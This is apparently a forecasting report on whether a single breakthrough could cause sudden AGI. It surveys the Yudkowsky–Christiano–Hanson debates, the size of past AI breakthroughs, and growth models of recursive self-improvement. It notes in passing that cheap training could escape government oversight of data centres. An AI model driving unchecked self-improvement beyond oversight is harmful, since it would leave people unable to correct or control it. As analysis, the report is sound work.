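Some of these verdicts depend on definitions. Genewein and colleagues note that some people use "continual learning" for any process in which an AI saves its work and reuses it later. AI already does this. But a model that rereads its notes still differs from an employee who has become better at the job.

The pieces that AI has gained since 2019 came from larger models, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software that gives models tools. Each improved over several versions, and no single discovery supplied them all. Continual learning could arrive the same way. But the two pieces that are furthest behind, continual learning and learning from few examples, are closely related. An AI has to learn from few examples to learn much from a week at work, so one advance might supply both.

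### Would the missing piece be simple?

Carmack expects the program for AGI to need only a few tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser. He bases this on human DNA, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. He estimates that about 40 megabytes of that describes the brain.

At 40 characters per line, that part's 40 megabytes would be about a million lines of code, still some thirty times as much as he expects AGI to need. Carmack does say that evolution produced inefficient code. His better evidence is that the core code of systems like GPT-3 and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is only thousands of lines long.

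But a short program can take a long time to find. Carmack put his own chance of success at only a couple of percent, and in 2025 he was testing a robot that plays Atari games with a camera and a mechanical joystick, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025).

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI could work like the brain, makes a similar argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks it runs a single learning algorithm, which nobody yet understands, in about 100 million similar units. The cortex didn't evolve for building rockets or computers, but people used it to learn to build both.

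The economist Robin Hanson has long held the opposite view. In his debate with Yudkowsky, which began in 2008, he argued that a capable mind consists of a very large number of useful parts and pieces of knowledge, so a team with one insight would still lack nearly all of them. For that reason, he admired Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering common-sense facts into a database by hand.

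Language models have since proved each of them partly right. The core program is short, as Yudkowsky's side of the debate would suggest, but it is useless without the human knowledge contained in trillions of words of text. A reader who replied to Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) came closer than either, suspecting that the code of a working AI would be relatively small and that a learning process would create the "mind" from it.

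Hanson's objection was stronger in 2008, when the inventor of a new learning algorithm would still have had to gather the knowledge afterwards. Today's models and their training data already contain that knowledge, so a missing piece that worked with existing models could have a large effect immediately.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises another doubt, which is that few of the many simple and valuable things people have invented caused a jump of more than ten years' progress. Someone who expects AGI to be different needs a reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, even compared with other simple inventions. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute past gains in efficiency mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

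### Humans and other apes

The human brain is the main reason for thinking intelligence might be an exception. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genes and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have been to the Moon. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a brain design can open up many new abilities at once. Evolution adds genes slowly, so there wasn't time for a separate improvement for each ability.

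Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering. Chimpanzees are reasonably good at surviving and reproducing. A breeder who had spent those millions of years selecting apes for useful work might have produced a long series of moderately useful ones. AI developers are selecting for useful work, so Christiano expects steadier progress from them.

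Yudkowsky answers that this explains why AI might follow a smoother path but doesn't show that it will. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a design that generalised far beyond the problems the design had evolved to solve.

There are at least three explanations of what changed in human evolution, and only the first clearly supports the breakthrough argument. Humans may have acquired a new kind of mental process, which would be like a single breakthrough that AI still lacks. Or the main change may have been brain size, since human brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. That would show that scaling works, and AI developers already increase effective compute more than threefold every year. Or, as AI Impacts suggests, the decisive change may have been language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. Without that knowledge, a human who grew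 up alone on an island would not build a rocket. Language models already start with much of it.

The comparison makes a breakthrough more plausible than the history of ordinary inventions would. But it is a single case, and biologists don't know which explanation is right.

### Would a weaker version come first?

Christiano's most important objection applies even if there is a simple missing piece. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would be nearly as useful, so companies would already be using it, and the world would be changing quickly when the better one arrived. He predicts that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Neither doubling had happened by late 2026.

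Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before the one that sets off self-reinforcing progress, but denies that it must be nearly as useful. Someone who has 19 of the 20 necessary insights may get far less than 95% of the result. An almost-critical nuclear reactor existed about an hour before the first critical one, but it produced no useful power. He also suggests that no cryptocurrency with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas had even a tenth of its transactions.

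The progress of language models has mostly fitted Christiano's expectation. Models that could do ten-minute tasks came before models that could do one-hour tasks, and people paid to use both. Byrnes grants that language models improve smoothly but argues that a new kind of AI might not. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early. An AI that learned like a brain would have to work everything out for itself. It would attract little attention until it could do something language models can't, and by then most of the difficult work would be over.

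He therefore expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, from the point where the new method still looks irrelevant. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*. He points out that the core of modern language models is also simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet they took many years of research. He expects early versions of a brain-like method to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. Researchers would need time to close that gap, and meanwhile they could combine the new method with language models.

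If methods improve threefold a year, the usual rate, a thousandfold gain takes a little over six years. At sixfold a year, it takes almost four. To achieve it in Byrnes's two years, researchers would have to improve the method about 32-fold a year. That is possible for a new method with many easy improvements left, but it would be far faster than any recorded rate for language models.

Another participant adds that each small step in evolution has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that each help a little, and AI developers could benefit from one part at a time. In reply, someone compares the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on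 whether researchers find the new method by improving working systems or by copying the brain.

Byrnes's argument also implies that the better language models become, the longer a rival method can go unnoticed, because it has to beat them before anyone cares. But its arrival would then change less, because the world would already have very capable AI.

### Is the computation already there?

Byrnes makes the boldest claim about hardware. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. That comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten Nvidia H100s, the standard data-centre chips of 2023, could do that many in about three weeks at full speed. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew the method, and governments could not control this training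 by monitoring large data centres.

His estimate depends on his view of which computations the brain performs, and brain researchers are far from agreeing on that. Sutskever says neurons might do more computation than people think.

The blogger Scott Alexander relies on a much weaker assumption in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared five years before ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They wouldn't have to repeat that scaling for a promising new method, because a company could run it straight away on the data centres it already has. This argument seems strong, provided the new method runs well on chips designed for the current one.

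Those data centres could make progress either more sudden or more gradual. Greenblatt estimates that a game-playing system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best humans. A company with that much spare computation could make this jump almost immediately. But it could also run a wasteful version of the method long before anyone had made it efficient, which would make progress more gradual. Greenblatt expects this, and thinks someone with a large cluster will have trained an AI that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

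A new method might also inherit the strengths of existing AI, which already reads faster and knows more than any person. If AI lacks only one ability it needs to work independently, the first system to have that ability would be far better than humans in many ways from the start. AI Impacts replies that people rarely have to replace a worker all at once. They can use AI for what it does well and do the rest themselves, so its strengths mostly have their effect before it gains the last missing ability. Programmers have used AI this way so far. Dividing the work like this is less effective when every step of a job requires the missing ability.

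### Does the new AI have to improve AI?

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect a sudden jump, but they disagree about its cause. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expects the jump when an AI understands the theory of AI well enough to do research as people do. Byrnes thinks self-improvement matters little, because by the time a brain-like AI is excellent at AI research, the same general ability will have made it excellent at everything else. Self-improvement would then only shorten an already short transition.

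Companies are betting on Yudkowsky's route. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that AI companies and investors were increasingly organising around the possibility that AI was starting to drive its own improvement. Lilian Weng, for example, had left the company she co-founded to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. A later section covers measurements of how much AI already speeds up research.

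The two routes could also combine, if today's AI found the missing piece. Byrnes rejected this idea in June 2025. He expected language models to remain helpful tools, in the same category as search engines. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of something that might be simple in hindsight but still go unsolved for a very long time. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. Finding a new learning algorithm is a different task, because nobody can state that problem as exactly. Still, Byrnes's comparison with search engines now seems to greatly underrate language models, and a piece that human researchers have missed for decades may be found sooner than he supposed.

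### One route among four

Genewein and colleagues give breakthroughs a smaller role. They treat continual learning, better memory and most of the other candidates as "evolutions" of current methods. Large teams are already working on these, some of which will be necessary for AGI. They use "paradigm shift" only for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or training method.

A paradigm shift in this sense is one of their four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and the other three don't require one. Scaling could provide millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running far faster than a person. Large groups of agents could divide work as companies do. Recursive self-improvement could come partly from agents learning to cooperate better.

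They also expect paradigm shifts to come mainly when current methods hit a ceiling. Alexander similarly argues that the leading companies have little reason to risk money on something else while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the alternatives they already knew about. Progress would then resume from where it had left off, so on a graph such a breakthrough would look like the old trend continuing.

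But his prediction is about the leading companies. Carmack and Sutskever each started a company to pursue ideas that those companies were neglecting, and Sutskever's has raised $3 billion. A company like theirs could make a discovery whether or not scaling had failed.

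## How large have past breakthroughs in AI been?

The best-known breakthroughs in language AI were each worth about one to four years of ordinary progress in training methods when they appeared. None caused a sudden leap in what the best models could do. But two of them probably account for most of the improvement in methods between 2012 and 2023, because their value kept growing for years.

### Two measures of size

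One way to measure a breakthrough is to estimate how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same result. Another is compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method trains a model with 10 units of computation and the old method would need 70 to match it, the gain is sevenfold.

A forecaster can convert the size of a gain into years of progress. If methods improve threefold a year, a sevenfold gain equals log 7 / log 3, or about 1.8 years of progress in methods. Effective compute as a whole grows about tenfold a year, so the same gain equals only about 0.8 years of total progress.

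How many years of progress a breakthrough is worth depends heavily on how fast the field was already moving. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how the best explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a 2,250-fold jump over the best earlier explosives. At the old rate, that jump would have taken more than 5,000 years. A 2,250-fold gain in AI training methods would be worth only seven years of progress, because these methods already improve quickly.

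### Sudden jumps in other technologies

Grace was reporting on an AI Impacts study of 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The researchers projected each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and looked for results far above the projection. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its projection, including the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. Five more put a trend between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 put a trend at least ten years ahead, but those trends were too noisy or too short for the jump to be remarkable.

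The researchers offered a bounty for examples of jumps and selected trends that seemed likely to contain one, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in this sample.

Even in this sample, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at its earlier rate, yet such jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress. For example, if a trend rises by one unit a year for 600 years and then jumps by 100 units, the jump takes up about one year in 600 but provides a seventh of the total rise. The 0.1% is therefore a starting estimate of the chance that AI will jump next year, and the 14% is a starting estimate of the chance that AI will reach AGI during a jump. The second estimate uses the share of progress because AGI is a level of ability, and the more of the progress comes from jumps, the more likely a jump is to carry AI past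 that level.

Neither figure transfers easily to AI. If methods improve threefold a year, a jump of even ten years would be a 59,000-fold gain. The two AI trends in the study had no jump close to that long. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. In chess, a result four years ahead of the trend was enough to stand out.

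Several of the jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly about as fast as the ocean liners of 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Planes gradually became faster and flew further, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. The plane that did so in 1919 crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who followed the speed and range of planes, and not just the crossing record, could have seen the jump coming.

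Fifteen of the trends also had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1986, for example, physicists discovered the first of a new family of superconductors, which was not far above the existing trend. A related material tripled the record temperature the next year, and others soon went higher. Grace warns that the link between jumps and growth rates is a quick observation that needs checking.

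### Is AGI an exception?

In an earlier review, AI Impacts looked for reasons why AGI might be more likely than other technologies to arrive in a jump. It found none convincing, though it considered the question open. The review covered several arguments about what happens when AI first reaches human level, as well as those about apes and simple algorithms.

One argument for expecting a sudden jump from AGI is that companies can copy software cheaply, so the first AGI could soon become millions of AGIs. AI Impacts replies that this is true of every program. A new audio player can spread across millions of computers without causing a jump, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can only enlarge a jump that something else causes.

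Another argument is that a slight improvement can have a huge payoff, as when a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts answers that developers will already be spending heavily to get a payoff that large, and the cost will cancel out much of the gain. Nuclear weapons fit this reply, since they were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. But the reply only concerns value for money, which was not why the United States built the atomic bomb. A government or company might likewise want a sudden gain in AI ability whatever it cost.

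A related argument is that AI could suddenly become much more valuable when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. AI Impacts points out that people vary widely in skill and that the gap between human and machine varies from task to task, so AI would overtake different workers at different times. AI has largely developed this way since, surpassing most people at programming contests while still failing at some basic tasks.

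According to the review, the rate of jumps in technology was "extremely low", but Grace concluded from the larger study that jumps were more common than expected. AI Impacts also wrote that it would consider a jump around AGI more likely if recent AI progress had included one.

### Three advances in language AI

The table compares three of the most important advances since 2017.

| | Transformer (2017) | Corrected scaling rule (2022) | Reasoning models (2024) |
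|---|---|---|---|
| What was new | A network that relates the words of a text directly to one another | A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from | Training a model to reason at length before it answers |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 7 to 77 times at first, perhaps 350 times by 2023 | Almost none in small models, 3.7 times by 2023 | About 10 times |
| Worth in years of better methods | 2 to 4 at first | About 1 | About 2 |
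| Time to spread | Several years | Unclear, but it needed no new software | A few months |
| Weaker version | Older networks that already used attention | The rule of 2020 | Models that reasoned step by step when asked |

Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a summary of what came before. The transformer instead uses "attention", which connects distant words directly, so chips can process a whole passage at once during training.

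Attention predated the transformer. Patel reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already noticed that attention could help models train in parallel and carry information across long texts. The argument is easier to make in hindsight, and Douglas has never finished the blog post setting it out. If he is right, people overlooked a simple and very valuable idea for two years, and there may be others like it. Patel thinks AI would be good at finding them, because it can patiently combine ideas from neighbouring fields. But the argument also implies that the transformer had useful predecessors, as Christiano would expect.

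Estimates of the transformer's value vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares 230 models and attributes a sevenfold gain to the transformer, about a fifth of all the gains from better methods over nine years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs side by side. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated a gap of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. Part of that gap comes from later refinements included in their transformer.

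Models became capable gradually after the transformer was introduced in 2017. In the METR data used for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds in 2019, GPT-3 nine seconds in 2020, and GPT-4 about five minutes in 2023.

The corrected scaling rule was a much smaller idea. A company with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for the best balance, which favoured large models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, so a company with a hundred times as much computation should make the model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much text. The first rule was wrong partly because the OpenAI researchers had tested only small models and had not counted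 all of each model's parameters.

The two rules give similar results at the sizes tested in 2020 but diverge as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 2023 the correction had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much computation. They assume that companies followed the first rule and then the second, which outsiders can't confirm for many models.

The best models' scores show no obvious jump from the correction. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which followed the new rule, came out less than four months after the company's Gopher and scored seven points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That was about ten months of progress at the time, when the best models were gaining about eight points a year. But OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from the same month, scored almost eight points higher than Chinchilla. Scores for models this old are very uncertain, though a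 jump equal to several years of progress would probably have been visible.

### How a few ideas can produce a smooth curve

According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues first looked for this gain in small models by removing improvements from a modern transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes combined gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with other studies' estimates for untested improvements included, the total stayed below a hundredfold.

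Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gave a far larger gain. Because the gains multiply, a fair comparison counts how many doublings each one provides.

| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Corrected scaling rule | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
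| Total | About 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

Measured in doublings, two ideas provided 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. The total gain they could account for is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain. If small improvements made up the whole difference, the two ideas would still account for about 72% of the doublings.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew because its error falls faster as training computation increases. The avoidable part of the error shrinks roughly in proportion to C^−α for the LSTM and C^−β for the transformer, where C is the computation used and β is larger than α. To match an LSTM trained with computation C, a transformer therefore needs computation proportional to C^(α/β). The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts, so it is proportional to C^(1 − α/β), which rises with C.

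The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year even if no one invents a new method. A researcher who compares each year's models with an LSTM will therefore see steady exponential progress in methods, but would see none by comparing them with a similar transformer from an earlier year.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. The fitted curves start at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10^22, over a million times as many. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the 352 figure. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since researchers have spent far more time learning how to scale transformers. The exact share is doubtful, but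 the gap did widen within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

Both sides of the debate can cite these results. Those who expect a breakthrough can say that a couple of ideas mattered more than all the rest, and that one of them was a change to a single ratio. They can also say that the next such idea might look unimpressive in a small test, so even its inventors could miss its importance. Those who expect steady progress can say that most of the gains came over several years, as companies bought more chips. A group without a large data centre would have gained little. For models trained with about 10^16 operations, the decade's better methods may have made training only about twenty times more efficient.

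But the curve was smooth partly because the transformer came early. If nobody had thought of it until 2023, and companies had already scaled up LSTMs to that year's budgets, the switch would have given a 352-fold gain at once. All the other improvements in the table came to less than tenfold over 11 years, so at that rate the switch would have equaled more than 25 years of progress in methods. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, so a 352-fold gain equals about two and a half years of total progress.

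Companies would probably never have spent so much on LSTMs, which are slow to train on parallel chips. But as Alexander points out, the data centres already exist, so a similar improvement on the transformer could deliver most of its benefit immediately.

### Reasoning models

Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops in 2023, a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would have. However, the longer reasoning requires more computation for every answer.

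The first version, o1-preview, was not clearly the best model available. In Epoch AI's data, it had a time horizon of 22 minutes in September 2024. Six weeks later, Anthropic released a conventional model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a horizon of 30 minutes. OpenAI's next reasoning models reached 39 minutes in December and 91 minutes the following April. In January 2025, just four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that anyone could download, and it scored higher than o1-preview on Epoch AI's index.

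In *GPT-5*, Wildeford calls the results OpenAI showed for its o3 model in December 2024 shocking and well beyond expectations, but describes the eventual release as slower and underwhelming. In May 2025 Douglas told Patel (2025) that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked", though he thought developers had shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics.

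Ryan Greenblatt had seen no "very large jumps" by August 2025. He thought the data might fit a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by a return to something like the old pace. Partly for this reason, he concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely.

### Faster progress after 2024

Later data suggest that the change lasted. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores on its index from December 2021 to December 2025. The best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the two lines did better than a single line 80–90% of the time, depending on the test.

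The bend comes five months before o1-preview, probably because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If scores jumped by about three points in September 2024 and then rose at the faster rate, a line without a jump would have to bend in April to reach the same level.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, including some that allowed for a jump, on four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well that curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, two separate lines, one for conventional models and one for reasoning models, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

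This resembles Grace's finding that a jump in other technologies was often the start of a faster trend. For forecasts of AGI, the faster trend matters more than the jump, which moved progress ahead by months rather than years.

It is less clear whether progress moved to a new steady pace or is still speeding up. Several steadily accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* warns that a real acceleration may not have a single starting point. These data end before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in October 2026.

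The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of task. The three measures that showed it consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change.

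## When does AI that improves AI become self-reinforcing?

AI that does AI research keeps speeding up its own progress only if the gains outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory whose researchers are all AIs. At first, its chips can run only one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies.

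If the second doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers, the two copies need 3 months to write them. If the third doubling takes 18 papers, four copies need 4.5 months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, since the third doubling takes more papers than the second. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

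### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be research input, the amount of work that goes into improving the software. The growth rate of S is

g = k × R^a × S^(−b)

Here k sets the overall pace and is unrelated to the k in Fermi's reactor. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^a, so the exponent a measures how much extra research helps. Doubling S divides the growth rate by 2^b, so the exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

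While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

g = k × S^(a−b)

The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves only if a is larger than b. The ratio a/b is called the returns to research, or r, and the threshold is r = 1.

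The table shows two cases with b = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the pace in early 2025.

| Doubling of S | Months at r = 1.2 | Months at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Third | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 13.8 |
| All five (a 32-fold gain) | 23 | 47 |

At r = 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next one takes 0.87 times as long. The infinite series 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … sums to about 7.7, so infinitely many doublings would take 7.7 times as long as the first, or 46 months if the first takes six. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

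Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between a and b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

S can't keep doubling forever, because a fixed set of chips can carry out only so many operations a second and any piece of research takes at least some of them. As S nears its ceiling, r falls below 1, and at the ceiling r is zero. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the ceiling to be only slightly above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research, so there might be a great deal of progress before S reaches it.

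The time needed to train each model also limits how fast progress can accelerate. At r = 1.2 the twentieth doubling would take 13 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In an August 2026 paper for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time from one AI to its successor shrinks rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't head towards infinity at any fixed date. So progress could keep speeding up for a long time without becoming infinite.

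### Three ways a breakthrough can enter

A breakthrough can raise S, k or r.

Suppose a new method makes all AI software four times as efficient overnight, a one-time rise in S. At r = 1.2, quadrupling the AI workforce would by itself multiply the growth rate by 4^1.2, or 5.3, but further ideas also become four times as hard to find, so growth is only 1.32 times as fast as before. At r = 0.7, the larger workforce would multiply growth by only 2.6, and dividing by the same factor of four slows growth to 0.66 times its earlier rate.

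In both cases the breakthrough skips the next two doublings and leaves the rest of the path unchanged, so progress that was going to slow down still does. Every later level of efficiency arrives about 11 months sooner at r = 1.2 and 13 months sooner at r = 0.7.

This assumes that the difficulty of finding ideas depends only on how efficient the software already is, but a completely new method might come with many easy improvements of its own. If the fourfold gain made further ideas no harder to find, growth would become 5.3 times as fast in the first case and 2.6 times as fast in the second. In the equation, this means raising k fourfold along with S.

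A breakthrough raises k if it makes every unit of research more productive, as a better way of choosing experiments might. Doubling k halves the time each doubling of S takes. At r = 1.2, the endless series of doublings then takes 23 months instead of 46. At r = 0.7, each doubling still takes longer than the last (3 months, 3.7 months, 4.5 months and so on), and by the time S has grown tenfold, growth has slowed to its rate before the breakthrough. Raising k therefore doesn't make growth accelerate at r = 0.7, though growth stays twice as fast as it would have been at the same level of S without the breakthrough.

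*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which more computing power, money or human effort speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying.

A rise in r can carry the system over the threshold. The rise could come from a larger a, if AI researchers learned to work in huge numbers without repeating one another's work, or from a smaller b, if a new line of research ran out of easy ideas more slowly. If the system is already near the threshold, a tiny rise can be enough. With b = 1, each doubling takes about 3.5% longer than the last at r = 0.95 and about 3.4% less time at r = 1.05. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by looking only at the first few doublings. After 20 doublings, a millionfold gain, the next doubling takes twice as long as the first at r = 0.95 and half as long at r = 1.05. Burtsev likewise warns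 that a system that has just crossed the threshold may look like one that is merely progressing quickly.

A group of companies can also cross the threshold together. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements of the same size there and 0.4 at the other, after allowing for the rising difficulty. Neither company could keep progress accelerating alone, but each improvement leads to 1.1 more across the pair. Burtsev shows that this can happen in general, so spreading improvements between companies faster might have the same effect as a scientific discovery.

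The argument that one small breakthrough could be enough therefore holds only if the breakthrough raises r from below 1 to above it, or lets AI take over the last research tasks that people still do. The efficiency gains that make headlines do neither, unless the better AI can also do those last tasks. If AI already did all the research and r was above 1, progress would accelerate without such a breakthrough.

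### Why the last human tasks matter

R grows in proportion to S only when AI does all the research. As long as people do part of it, they limit how much it can speed up.

Suppose a project would take a researcher ten hours, and AI can do nine hours of that work 100 times as fast. The AI's part takes about five minutes and the researcher's part still takes an hour, so the project takes about 65 minutes and research is 9.2 times as fast. If AI also did the last hour of work, the project would take six minutes and research would be 100 times as fast.

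| Speed of AI compared with a person | Speed-up if AI does 90% of the work | Speed-up if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 1,000 times |

The middle column can never reach 10. When AI goes from 100 to 1,000 times human speed, research gets only 8% faster, although with b = 1 a tenfold rise in S makes ideas ten times as hard to find. The feedback then almost disappears, whatever the value of r. But an AI that learned to do the last hour of work would immediately make research almost 11 times as fast, even if it was no better at anything else. This is the clearest way a seemingly small advance could have a very large effect.

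Real research is more flexible than this example. A company could hire more people for the tasks that AI can't do, or replace some human judgement with a larger number of cheap trials.

Progress may become self-reinforcing even if AI never takes over every research task, as long as the human share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough. Suppose that share halves each time AI's speed doubles, from 10% at ten times human speed to 5% at 20 times and 2.5% at 40 times. Research as a whole then runs 5.3, 10.3 and 20.3 times as fast, so its speed also nearly doubles at each step. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, which found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

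A similar limit applies if AI can improve only some parts of the software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this would cause temporary "growth spurts". If half of the cost of training comes from a step that AI can improve and half from a step it can't, making the first step free only doubles overall efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI can help with the other step.

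Full automation would also greatly enlarge the workforce, even before any further feedback. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

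These figures assume that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Its rough guess is that full automation would shorten the doubling time of software from six months to one or two months. If r was below 1, this speed-up would still happen, but it would fade.

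### Forethought's estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Forethought estimates that computer algorithms in general typically improve by 28% a year while the research workforce grows by about 7%, which gives an r of about 4. It advises treating this figure especially cautiously.

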